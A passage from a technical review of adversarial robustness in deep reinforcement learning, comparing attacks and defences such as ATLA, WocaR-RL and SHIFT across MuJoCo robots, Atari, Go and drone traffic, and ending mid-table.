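To find a lower bound, they consider every distribution of episodes within a certain distance of the unattacked one. This set includes every distribution the adversary can bring about, and finding the worst one in the set means solving an optimization problem with only two variables. They solve it on a small sample of episodes, then estimate the bound on a larger sample so that it holds with 99 percent confidence. The derivation assumes the adversary perturbs only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues had shown that an adversary with a total budget in the L₂ norm can do no better than to use all of it at the first step.

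Li and colleagues tested total budgets from 0 to 1 on the landing task Lunar Lander, the pole-balancing task CartPole and a machine replacement problem, but did not report the sizes of their networks. Training with some risk aversion generally raised the certified bounds, especially at large budgets, but too much risk aversion lowered them again. On Lunar Lander, the bounds on the average return improved as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and got worse at −0.8.

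For the L₁ norm (the sum of the absolute changes), the permitted distance between the distributions is 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1, where 1 means no overlap. The noise on Lunar Lander had σ = 0.05, so the distance is already 0.95 at ε = 0.2 and practically 1 at ε = 1. At such large budgets, the bound depends almost entirely on the lowest returns that can occur, so policies trained to avoid low returns should do well by this measure whether or not they handle false readings better.

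On the machine replacement problem, σ was 0.5 and the distance at ε = 1 is only 0.68, so the bound is still informative about typical episodes. The agent observes how worn a machine is, on a scale from 0 to 10, and can repair it for a cost of 2 or risk a breakdown that costs 5. The best policy repairs the machine once wear passes a threshold. A risk-averse policy has a lower threshold, and Li and colleagues argue that it is therefore more likely to make the same repair decision when the reading is wrong. If the threshold is too low, the agent makes unnecessary repairs and the certified return falls.

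## How robustness is tested, and why reported figures shrink

For a robot with continuous sensor readings, nobody can compute W, the return under the strongest permitted adversary. Testers instead attack the policy in several ways and report the lowest return they obtain. Because W is the minimum over all permitted adversaries, this figure is an upper bound on W, apart from sampling error. If the attacks are weak or badly tuned, the policy looks more robust than it is, and a stronger attack can lower the figure.

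ATLA's best Ant policy kept a return of at least 3765 in the original tests, but the PA-AD attack later reduced this to 220. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022), which introduced WocaR-RL, warns that an adversary trained by reinforcement learning may never find the best attack, so returns measured under it can be "overly optimistic".

### Attackers need tuning too

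A learned attacker is trained in its own run, with its own learning rates, network and algorithm. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* compares SA-RL attackers trained with PPO and with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience and rewards random actions. On Walker2d, a policy trained with the smoothness regularizer kept a return of 4101 against the PPO-trained attacker but only 293 against the SAC-trained one. On Hopper the order was reversed, and the regularized policy kept 1528 against the PPO-trained attacker and 3686 against the SAC-trained one. A tester who used only one algorithm would have badly overestimated the robustness of one of these policies.

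Andam and colleagues tested whether attacker settings that work well against one defence also work well against another. They trained policies with six methods and attacked each with PA-AD in 432 configurations, which differed in learning rates, activation function and other settings. For each defence they picked the 5 percent of configurations (about 22) that lowered the return most. They compared these sets by Jaccard similarity, the number of configurations in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For example, two sets of 22 that share 4 configurations have a similarity of 4/40, or 0.1. The similarities were low, so the settings that work best against one defence often fail against another. A tester therefore has to tune the attacker separately for each policy.

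Earlier papers typically tried between 30 and 200 attackers, which can easily be too few. A random sample of 30 from Sun and colleagues' 216 SA-RL configurations for Walker2d would have had only a 14 percent chance of including the strongest one. Some attacks may need less searching. When Andam and colleagues tested random samples of up to 56 Robust Sarsa configurations against a PA-ATLA policy, no sample beat the best attacker from their full grid, but the larger samples came close.

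### Six methods against 2,328 attackers each

In their main evaluation, Andam and colleagues tested the smoothness regularizer, RADIAL, ATLA, PA-ATLA, WocaR-RL and their own method, Advis, on three robots. Each policy faced 1,296 PA-AD attackers (432 configurations with three random seeds each), 600 SA-RL attackers and 432 Robust Sarsa attackers. Each attacker played 1,000 episodes. The evaluation took about 8,292 CPU-hours per robot, or nearly a year on one processor, not counting the search for good training settings.

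Each cell gives the clean return and then the lowest return under any attacker:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smoothness regularizer | 4903 / 3796 | 3555 / 1129 | 6129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4054 / 4028 | 3487 / 859 | 3114 / 543 |
| ATLA | 5401 / 343 | 3261 / 869 | 6132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4294 / 1934 | 3106 / 615 | 5781 / 1624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5666 / −89 | 3317 / 596 | 6403 / 185 |
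| Advis | 4781 / 4111 | 2600 / 1569 | 4627 / 2155 |

WocaR-RL has the highest clean return on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and the lowest attacked return on all three robots. Its HalfCheetah return drops from 5666 to −89 under attack, which means the robot no longer makes forward progress. Advis has the highest attacked return on every robot, but on HalfCheetah it leads RADIAL by only 83 points, and both policies' returns have a standard deviation of more than 500 across episodes.

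Robust Sarsa, the older attack, did surprisingly well, producing ten of the 18 lowest returns in the table, compared with seven for SA-RL and one for PA-AD. A companion paper, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), reports that PA-AD used the most computing time, 935 of the 1,382 CPU-hours per policy and robot, while Robust Sarsa used 172. PA-AD's weak results may be partly due to its implementation, which computed each perturbation with a single gradient step, but they are still a reason not to test only with the newest attacks. The PA-ATLA policy for Walker2d kept a return of 4701 under SA-RL and 3737 under PA-AD, but only 1624 under Robust Sarsa. SA-RL and PA-AD both learn by reinforcement learning, as did the adversary the policy had trained with.

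The ranking warrants some caution because Andam and colleagues were testing their own method. The policies were small and had no memory, and they trained for less than half as long as the original ATLA policies. For each method, the researchers also made their final choice of training settings by picking the configuration with the highest return under the full set of attackers. This favours policies that happen to suit the weaknesses of these particular attackers. Attackers trained after that choice would probably lower the figures for all six methods.

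Advis's lead also depends on the test. For policies trained with A3C instead of PPO, Andam and colleagues compared Advis only with the regularizer and RADIAL, and only under Robust Sarsa. Advis led clearly on Walker2d, but on Hopper it scored 996, against 992 for the regularizer. In the PPO tests, its lead over the regularizer on Hopper also nearly vanished when they raised the attacker's budget from 0.075 to 0.1 (1116 against 1079).

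### Putting the regularizer back

To isolate what each method contributes, Andam and colleagues left the smoothness regularizer out of the other five methods. For WocaR-RL, this removes one of the three parts of the published method. The policy can still learn from the worst-case critic which actions are dangerous, but if a small error in a sensor reading changes the torque a lot, the adversary can still trigger those actions. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* gives this as the reason for including a regularizer.

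In the companion paper, Andam and colleagues put it back and repeated the test with the same numbers of attackers. The table gives the lowest return under any attacker, with the Advis results from the other paper for comparison.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WocaR-RL without regularizer | −89 | 596 | 185 |
| WocaR-RL with regularizer | 4397 | 1151 | 4444 |
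| RADIAL without regularizer | 4028 | 859 | 543 |
| RADIAL with regularizer | 4614 | 1054 | 3977 |
| Advis | 4111 | 1569 | 2155 |

With the regularizer, both older methods beat Advis on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and Advis still leads only on Hopper. WocaR-RL therefore ranks last only when its worst-case critic is used without the regularizer. On Walker2d, neither component is much use without the other, since the regularizer alone left only 401 and the critic alone 185.

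The companion paper also introduces methods that adjust the weight of the robustness penalty during training. In two of the three versions, the weight rises when the estimated loss under attack exceeds a tolerance, such as 20 percent of the clean return, and falls otherwise. The best version on each robot kept a return of 4802 on HalfCheetah, 1487 on Hopper and 4644 on Walker2d. The tolerance strongly affects the result. Under the Robust Sarsa attack, a HalfCheetah policy trained with a tolerance of 20 percent kept 4680, while one trained with the stricter 10 percent kept only 888.

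### Differences between papers and their code

Researchers in this field often build on earlier code. According to Andam and colleagues, the WocaR-RL code extends the ATLA code, which extends the code for the smoothness regularizer. One file may contain several training methods and the attacks that test them, so it is hard to tell which lines affect a given result.

The noise error described earlier, in the search for the regularizer's penalty, spread this way. Policies trained with the faulty search had little protection early in training, even though the training log showed a reassuringly low penalty. WocaR-RL's missing state weights and fixed budget are a different kind of error, because there the code does not implement the paper's method.

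Andam and colleagues list several more discrepancies. RADIAL's paper replaces the probability ratio in PPO's objective with a worst-case ratio, while its code takes the minimum over six terms, computed from the lowest, highest and actual ratios with and without clipping. If the lowest and highest ratios are correct bounds, the extra terms never change the minimum, so this difference is probably harmless. But the code also weights the ordinary loss by κ and the robust loss by 1 − κ, so increasing the weight on robustness reduces the weight on ordinary performance. PA-AD's original robot experiments used an objective that its paper recommends for discrete actions.

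Andam and colleagues' reimplementation also differs from the originals. Unlike the original code, it increases the budget gradually when training the policy in ATLA, because they found this important for convergence. They also had to use newer versions of the simulated robots, because the old code runs only on versions that are no longer maintained. A lower score in their table than in the original paper can therefore come from stronger attackers, a different implementation or a changed environment.

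The theory also contained an error. Andam and colleagues show that the factor α in Zhang and colleagues' bound on lost value should be 2 max |R| / (1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the correction raises α from 19,802 to 20,000, which is too small a change to matter in practice.

### Mean, minimum and the worst few percent

With thousands of attackers per policy, the ranking of policies depends on how the tester summarizes the results. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst few percent of attackers. Suppose a tester runs the same 100 attackers against two policies. Policy A earns a return of 5000 against 97 of them and 0 against the other three, while policy B earns 3000 against all of them.

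| Policy | Mean | Worst 10% | Worst 5% | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4850 | 3500 | 2000 | 0 |
| B | 3000 | 3000 | 3000 | 3000 |

A does better on the mean and the average over the worst 10 percent, and B does better on the other two measures. Andam and colleagues found the same problem in real data when they compared five policies under 432 PA-AD attackers. The policy that ranked first by both mean and median scored almost nothing against some attackers. Another policy had no such failures but ranked first only on measures that focus on the worst results.

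In the main evaluation, the ranking on Walker2d depended on the share of attackers included in the average. Advis did better than the smoothness regularizer against the worst 1 or 2 percent of attackers, roughly 23 to 47 of them, but the regularizer did better over larger shares, up to 10 percent. The regularizer's minimum of 401 evidently came from a small group of attackers, and most of the others harmed it less. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, Advis led at every share from 1 to 10 percent.

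Andam and colleagues recommend small shares where a rare failure would be unacceptable and larger ones elsewhere. But the mean and CVaR depend on which attackers the tester includes. If the tester adds 100 harmless attackers to the example above, policy A's average over the worst 5 percent rises from 2000 to 3500 and its minimum stays at 0, although the policy is as vulnerable as before. The minimum is the relevant figure for an adversary who can keep trying until something works. CVaR better indicates how hard that adversary would have to search.

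### Variation between episodes and training runs

Reporting the lowest score across attackers can still hide failed episodes. Andam and colleagues summarize the 1000 episodes for each attacker by the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the results. Suppose an attack makes a robot fall immediately in 24 percent of episodes, for a return of 0, and the return is 5000 in the rest. The mean is 3800, but the interquartile mean is 5000 because it discards the lowest quarter of results, which includes all the falls.

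Averages over few episodes are noisy. On Walker2d, standard deviations of around 2000 are common because the robot either falls early or walks to the end. A mean over 20 episodes therefore has a standard error of about 450, compared with 63 over 1000 episodes. The lowest of many noisy averages also tends to be low partly by chance. If all 2,328 attackers were equally strong, the lowest of their 1000-episode averages would typically be about 200 points too low. Rerunning the strongest attacker on new episodes removes this bias.

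Testing over more episodes does not help with differences between training runs. With the same method and settings, one random seed can produce a robust policy and another a fragile one. Suppose 30 percent of runs produce a policy that collapses under attack. If the developer trains three policies and reports the median, that policy will be fragile 22 percent of the time. With the median of 21 runs, the number Zhang and colleagues used in 2021, the chance falls to about 3 percent. Reporting the best of three also lowers it to just under 3 percent, but the reported figure is then a poor guide to what the next run will produce. Andam and colleagues trained with three seeds, so a gap of a few hundred points between two methods in their tables may reflect luck in training.

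### Re-evaluations by other groups

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, from 2025, re-evaluated the main methods while testing one of its own. For each method it attacked the policy from the median training run with random noise, gradient attacks, Robust Sarsa, and SA-RL and PA-AD attackers trained with both PPO and SAC. WocaR-RL had its regularizer, and the other policies had memory where the published code offered it. These are the lowest returns for the PPO policies:

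| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | −128 | 871 | 540 | −404 |
| Smoothness regularizer | 2839 | 1528 | 281 | 3196 |
| ATLA | 3504 | 1806 | 2359 | 2408 |
| PA-ATLA | 3235 | 1020 | 1625 | 2700 |
| WocaR-RL | 1566 | 1575 | 3791 | −637 |

No method is best on every robot. WocaR-RL is the best of the five on Walker2d but does worse than unprotected PPO on Ant, although its original paper claimed better results than ATLA and PA-ATLA against a variety of attacks. PA-ATLA had lower returns under attack on every robot than in Sun and colleagues' tests, where its lowest returns ranged from 1529 on Hopper to 3840 on HalfCheetah.

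On Walker2d, the smoothness regularizer alone collapses under the strongest attack in both this study and that of Andam and colleagues (rewards of 281 and 401), whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 2908 in 2021. WocaR-RL does well on Walker2d in both studies if it includes the regularizer. The two studies' results differ most for ATLA on HalfCheetah, which kept a reward of 3504 in the 2025 study and 343 in the 2026 study. The 2025 version trained for 10 million steps and included the regularizer, so the two figures come from quite different policies.

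The 2025 tests also covered policies trained with SAC. On Hopper, an unprotected SAC policy averaged a return of 2979 under the strongest attack, far more than any protected PPO policy in the table, but on Ant unprotected SAC fell to −1953. The paper's own SAC-based methods had the highest worst-case returns on HalfCheetah and Hopper. On Ant, the better of the two averaged 2757, less than PPO with the smoothness regularizer. Each average covers only 20 episodes, and the returns on Ant often had standard deviations above 1000.

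In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) put 17 robust training methods, including ATLA with and without the regularizer, into one library and tested them under 273 combinations of disturbances, including false observations, altered actions, changed dynamics and delays. On average the robust methods did better than ordinary ones, but both got much worse as the disturbances grew. The type of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well, so a developer who expects false sensor readings has to test the candidates on the task itself rather than choose one by its stated purpose.

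## What retraining costs and what it leaves unprotected

Retraining can lower the return a policy earns when nobody attacks it. It also prepares the policy only for the kinds of change that occurred in training, and an attacker, a camera fault or an opponent may produce others.

### When robustness lowers the clean return

In Zhang and colleagues' 2021 tests, the smoothness regularizer cut the clean return on HalfCheetah almost in half, from 7117 to 3632, and on Ant by a quarter. It hardly changed the clean return on Walker2d and raised it on Hopper. In the 2020 tests, it also raised the clean return on Humanoid.

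A model with a single sensor reading shows where the loss comes from. Suppose the best torque is k* times the reading, and a policy that multiplies by k instead loses c(k* − k)² of its return. An error of ε in the reading changes the torque by kε, so the regularizer adds a penalty of ½κ(kε/σ)², where σ is the standard deviation of the torque and κ is the weight of the penalty. The sum of the two is smallest at

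k = k* / (1 + κε² / (2cσ²))

The policy therefore reacts too weakly to every reading, including accurate ones. The shortfall grows quickly with the budget and matters most in tasks that need strong reactions. The results fit this pattern, since HalfCheetah and Ant, which lost clean return, had the largest budget, 0.15. Hopper and Humanoid had 0.075, and Walker2d had 0.05. Five robots are too few to separate the effect of the budget from other differences between the tasks.

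Smoothness can also help a policy that nobody attacks. The standard deviation of clean return across episodes was more than 500 for the ordinary hopper and 2 for the regularized one, presumably because the ordinary policy fell in some episodes and the smoother one did not. HalfCheetah's episodes do not end with a fall, and its ordinary policy's return had a standard deviation of only 98, so the regularizer had few failures to prevent. Hopper's clean return rose at a moderate penalty weight but dropped to 1436 at the highest one.

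Losing half the clean return is not the necessary price of protection on HalfCheetah. ATLA with memory and the regularizer had a clean return of 6157 and an attacked return of 4806, and so beat the regularizer alone on both counts. Whether even this smaller price is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. If a fraction p of episodes are under attack, the average returns are

- 7117 − 7777p for ordinary PPO,
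- 3632 − 604p for the regularizer alone,
- 6157 − 1351p for ATLA with memory and the regularizer.

The regularized policy outperforms ordinary PPO on average only if attackers strike in more than about 49 percent of episodes. For the ATLA policy, the threshold is 15 percent. Average performance is the wrong criterion if a single failure is unacceptable, but many applications of simulated or physical robots can tolerate one.

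### Switching between policies

A policy fixed in advance for the worst case gives up return whenever the attack is weak or absent. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, therefore prepare several policies and choose among them during use. They keep only non-dominated policies. A policy is dominated if some other policy, or a random choice among others, does at least as well against every adversary and better against at least one. Here is an invented example:

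| Policy | No attack | Weak attack | Strong attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 75 | 30 |
| C | 55 | 55 | 50 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 25 |

B dominates D, so a developer can drop D. Each of the other three policies is best in one column, so a developer who does not know which column will apply has a reason to keep all three. Training adds policies to the set one at a time, each chosen to do well where the existing ones do badly.

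During use, the agent plays one policy per episode, observes the return and becomes more likely to choose policies that have done well. This is an adversarial bandit problem. With K policies and T episodes, standard algorithms guarantee that the average shortfall against the best single policy in the set is at most on the order of √(K ln K / T), as a share of the range of possible returns. Ignoring a constant factor, that is about 18 percent for three policies after 100 episodes and 6 percent after 1000.

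Liu, Deng and colleagues report better returns on MuJoCo robots, both with and without attacks. But the agent has to be told its return after each episode, and a finished policy often receives no reward signal. The agent also has to survive its early mistakes, so the method suits a recommendation system better than a car. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* adds that game-theoretic methods of this kind take a lot of computation to train and do not scale to images.

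### Keeping the task achievable during training

Another response is to weaken the training adversary where its full strength would make the task impossible. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. An agent can recover from a badly wrong observation on open ground, but the same error on the bridge makes it fall. If the bridge is the only way to the goal, an agent under constant full-strength attack never succeeds and so has nothing to learn from.

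They call an attack ξ α-reward-preserving if, for every state s and action a,

Q_ξ(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α [ Q_clean(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a) ]

Each Q is the value of the best possible policy for one condition, which is either the attack ξ, the worst permitted attack or no attack. The number α lies between 0 and 1. If an action is worth 10 without an attack and 2 under the worst permitted attack, then at α = 0.6 the adversary must still allow the agent to obtain at least 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8.

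The limit also affects which route the agent learns to take. Suppose crossing the bridge is worth 10 without an attack and 2 in the worst case, while a detour is worth 8 and 6. If the adversary uses its full allowance, the values during training are roughly as follows:

| α | Bridge | Detour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| 0.7 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 8.0 |

The agent prefers the detour when the gain in the worst case (here 4) exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss without an attack (here 2). This works only if the perturbation set is moderate in size. If the set is so large that the worst attack removes all reward everywhere, Q_worst is the same for every action. The agent then ranks actions as it would without an attack and has no reason to avoid the bridge.

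Nobody can compute these values for a neural network policy, so the practical method approximates them. At each step of training:

1. A gradient attack chooses the direction of the perturbation.
2. A critic estimates the return for 40 candidate sizes, each three quarters of the one before.
3. The program finds the largest size whose estimated return still meets the α threshold.
4. It draws the actual size at random, usually below that limit and occasionally above it, so that the critic also gets data on sizes it would otherwise never observe.

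The best policy against each attack is unknown, so the critic's estimates are for a slightly older copy of the policy. The threshold therefore preserves the reward that this copy can earn, which may be less than a better policy could earn.

Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah by training a finished SAC policy for another 30 million steps. Policies trained at a constant perturbation size did well only near that size. Drawing the size uniformly at random gave broader protection. Training with α = 0.6 did better than both across the range of attacks and kept a higher clean return.

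The evidence is still narrow. It covers observation attacks on one robot, with three training runs per setting, and the main comparison uses a gradient attack on single time steps rather than an adversary trained by reinforcement learning. HalfCheetah is also an easy test for a method designed around narrow bridges, since no single mistake ends its episodes. The method limits only the training adversary. A real attacker can use full strength on the bridge, and a policy trained this way has seldom or never practised against full-strength attacks there.

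### Ordinary changes to the image

All the methods so far define robustness by a limit on how much each input number can change. Tilting a camera by two degrees exceeds that limit because it changes many pixels by large amounts, although a person would hardly notice. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari policies against six such changes: brightness and contrast, blur, rotation, a shift by one or two pixels, a slight change of perspective, and compression artefacts. Korkmaz applied the same change to every frame and used no information about the policy.

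Korkmaz measured damage as the share of the possible score that the policy lost, so 0 means no effect and 1 means total collapse. Ordinary policies were about as vulnerable to the simple changes as to an optimized attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that alters the action. In Pong, a 3-degree rotation caused damage of 0.99 and the optimized attack 0.995. In JamesBond, a change in brightness and contrast caused damage of 0.91 and the optimized attack only 0.45.

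The more controversial claim is that adversarial training makes policies less robust to such changes. The study compared a policy trained with ordinary double DQN (a refinement of DQN) to one trained with the smoothness regularizer and one trained with RADIAL. The table gives the average damage over ten runs.

| Change | BankHeist: ordinary | Regularizer | RADIAL | Pong: ordinary | Regularizer | RADIAL |
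| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Rotation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shift | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Perspective | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

These figures do not support the claim. Nearly every policy fails, so there is little to compare. The one large difference favours the regularizer, which made the BankHeist policy immune to blur. The changes were strong because the study reused settings that had already made ordinary policies fail.

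A second experiment, which varied the strength of four of the changes, supports this. Surprisingly, raising the brightness by 3.1 to 20 shades on a 255-shade scale made the adversarially trained policy collapse but barely affected the ordinary one. The collapse doesn't contradict any certificate, because even the smallest of these increases is about three times the one-shade budget that is usual in such training.

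Korkmaz proposes an explanation based on spatial frequency. Optimized perturbations mostly add fine detail to an image, whereas a change in brightness affects large areas evenly. A policy that learns to ignore fine detail may come to depend more on broad differences in brightness. The regularized policy's immunity to blur, which removes fine detail, fits this explanation, but RADIAL's collapse under the same blur does not. The safest conclusion is that robustness to small pixel changes is weak evidence of robustness to other changes, and that training for it can make a policy more vulnerable to some of them.

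### Attacks that change what an image shows

A rotated Pong screen still shows the ball in the right place relative to the paddle. In 2025, *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* introduced SHIFT, an attack that changes what the image shows. In one example from a driving simulator, the attack removes pedestrians on a crosswalk from the camera image as a car approaches, and the car drives on.

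SHIFT uses a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by removing noise from a random pattern in many small steps. The attacker trains it on unattacked episodes to produce the next frame from the last four frames and actions. At each step, the attacker adjusts the image in two ways. The first adjustment follows the gradient of Q(s, π(ŝ)) towards frames that make the policy choose a bad action in the true state s. The second makes the frame look realistic by moving it towards images that an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and restore ordinary frames, can restore accurately.

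The attack has two versions. SHIFT-O generates each frame from the true history, so the false image resembles the real scene except for details such as the missing pedestrians. SHIFT-I generates each frame from the false frames the policy has already received. Together, these frames form a consistent imaginary episode, such as one in which the car has already passed the crosswalk.

The table shows scores under attacks at every time step, averaged over ten runs. DP-DQN and DMBP defend by using their own diffusion models to reconstruct the true frame from a perturbed one. CAR-DQN, mentioned earlier, keeps the largest error in the Q-values small.

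| Policy | Pong, SHIFT-O | Pong, SHIFT-I | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I | Driving, SHIFT-O | Driving, SHIFT-I |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 | −21.0 | 10.2 | 15.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 | −21.0 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
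| DMBP | −14.0 | −20.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

Without an attack, ordinary DQN scores 21 in Pong, 34.1 in Freeway and 40.3 in the driving task. Against an attack they were not designed for, the defences give almost no protection in Pong, but in Freeway they keep more than half of DQN's unattacked score in most cases. In the driving task, the three policies trained for robustness without a diffusion model did worse than ordinary DQN.

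The content of the altered frame matters more than the size of the change. Against DP-DQN in Freeway, PA-AD with a budget of 15/255 lowered the score only to 29.0, and Korkmaz's one-degree rotation lowered it to 27.2. SHIFT-I lowered it to 10.6 and changed the action at about half of all steps. DP-DQN can remove noise from a frame, but this doesn't help against SHIFT-I, which produces a realistic, noise-free frame of a different situation.

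To do this, the attacker needs the policy and its Q-function, knowledge of the defence, the true state at every step and a separate diffusion model for each environment. A defender could also detect the attack. With SHIFT-O, pedestrians vanish from one frame to the next. SHIFT-I avoids such jumps, but its imaginary episode drifts so far from reality that a single true frame would reveal the attack. SHIFT-O is also weaker when it attacks less often. In Doom, when it perturbed a quarter of the frames, five of the six policies still scored between 55 and 65, compared with 75 for ordinary DQN without an attack.

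### Opponents who act within the rules

An opponent can attack a policy without access to its camera. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) trained opponents against finished policies for two-player games between simulated robots. The finished policies had learned by playing against earlier versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1360 million time steps. Each policy observes its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints. The adversary trained with PPO for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores, and received a reward only for winning.

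In the game You Shall Not Pass, a runner has to get past a blocker to a finish line. A normal blocker won 47 percent of games, while an adversarial blocker won 86 percent without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. Blockers that moved randomly or stayed still won less than 1 percent, so unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain the result.

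Gleave and colleagues then replaced the runner's information about its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. This blinded runner won 99 percent of its games against the adversary, while its losses to a normal blocker rose from 47 to 78 percent. The adversary's positions therefore worked as false observations do, by triggering the wrong actions. (The network's internal activations also differed from those in normal games.)

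The attack was weaker in sumo matches, especially between four-legged robots. A humanoid that falls in sumo loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of three opponents fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62 and 45 percent of games against the other two, less than normal opponents did. It did worse when the wrestlers were four-legged. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary controlling fewer readings, 15 instead of 24, though a four-legged robot is also harder to topple.

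The standard remedy, continuing the runner's training against the adversary, cut the adversary's win rate from 87 percent to around 10 percent, but the runner lost its skill against a normal blocker. Training against both the adversary and a normal blocker preserved most of that skill, though the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48 to 57 percent. New adversaries trained against either retrained runner won at least as often as the original adversary had.

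Retraining still gave the runner some protection, because the new adversaries had to interfere physically, by lying where the runner would trip over them, instead of merely confusing it. Gleave and colleagues took this as a reason to try the defence on a larger scale, with more adversaries and longer training.

### Retraining a superhuman Go program

Go is a better test of that hope. The rules fix what an opponent may do, so no one has to guess a perturbation set, and the best programs have learned from enormous numbers of games against strong opponents. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attacks on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Training the adversaries took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. They won more than 99 percent of games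 against KataGo without search, and more than 97 percent when it searched enough to play at a superhuman level.

The adversaries lose to amateur Go players, but they beat KataGo by exploiting a specific error. In the best-known attack, called cyclic, KataGo forms a ring of stones that it wrongly judges to be safe, and the adversary surrounds and captures the ring. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs consistently. The same adversaries also beat other programs without further training, which would be unlikely if the flaw were purely an accident of one network.

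KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that the core weakness persisted in the retrained versions. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) then tested three defences more thoroughly: training on hand-made positions, repeatedly training against new adversaries, and replacing the usual convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different type of image network. Retraining protected against known attacks, but none of the defended programs withstood freshly trained adversaries. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the cyclic pattern.

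The programs had learned to recognize particular examples of the trap without learning to judge rings of stones in general. Robustness tests against the adversaries used in training would not have revealed this. The experiments make it hard to argue that a policy becomes robust simply by becoming very good at its task, though they don't show that more rounds of retraining or more varied adversaries would also fail.

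### Choosing a perturbation set

The failures above have different causes, and training on a larger set of perturbations fixes only some of them. If a policy fails when the image gets slightly brighter, the developer can add brightness changes to training. The brighter image still contains everything the policy needs, and retraining may reduce clean return only slightly.

Suppose an adversary can erase every pedestrian from the policy's observations, so that every crosswalk looks empty. If braking at a crosswalk carries a penalty of 1 and hitting a pedestrian carries a penalty of 1000, braking is the better choice when more than one crosswalk in 1000 has somebody on it. In that case, successful retraining against this adversary produces a car that brakes at every crosswalk. The car can avoid this only with another source of information, such as a second sensor that the attacker doesn't control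 or the memory of a pedestrian who was there a moment ago.

Even a correctly chosen set may not be enough, as in Go, because training covers only the part of it that the adversary finds. A developer therefore has to decide separately what to train against and what to test against. It makes sense to derive the training set from known sensor errors, with a separate budget for each reading, and to keep it small enough to preserve the clean return. The tests can be much broader, because brightness changes, rotations and new opponents don't reduce the clean return if they appear only in tests. The developer can use failures in these tests to identify which safeguards the policy needs outside the network.

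### Filtering at run time

One such safeguard corrects the policy's input or output while it operates. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compares the two for delivery drones with unreliable satellite navigation. In the simulation, about 65 drones fly along crossing and merging routes. Each drone runs a PPO policy, trained only on accurate positions, that decides every second whether to slow down, hold its speed or accelerate. Two drones less than 100 metres apart count as a near collision.

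The degraded observation is

o = (1 − R)s + Rξ

where s is the true state, ξ is a false state chosen to hide danger, and R between 0 and 1 is the severity. The false state may differ from the true one by up to 60 metres in each position coordinate and 2 metres per second in speed. The true position is therefore always within 60R metres of the observed one in each coordinate.

Both filters assume a severity R_max and estimate the most dangerous traffic situation it allows. At R_max = 0.7, they shift the observed positions of each pair of drones up to 42 metres towards each other in each coordinate. They also assume that a drone heading towards another flies 1.4 metres per second faster than observed.

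The action filter then checks the policy's chosen action. It computes a safety margin

h = d² − 100² + c (r · v)

where d is the distance between two drones, r is their relative position, v is their relative velocity and c is a weight. The product r · v is negative when the drones approach each other. If an action would reduce h by more than a fifth within one second, the filter replaces it with the closest action that does not. The observation filter leaves the action alone. It gives the policy the dangerous version of the traffic as its input and lets the policy respond.

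The action filter made almost no difference. The observation filter, with R_max = 0.7, reduced near collisions from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode, averaged over all levels of severity:

| Severity R | Without filter | With observation filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
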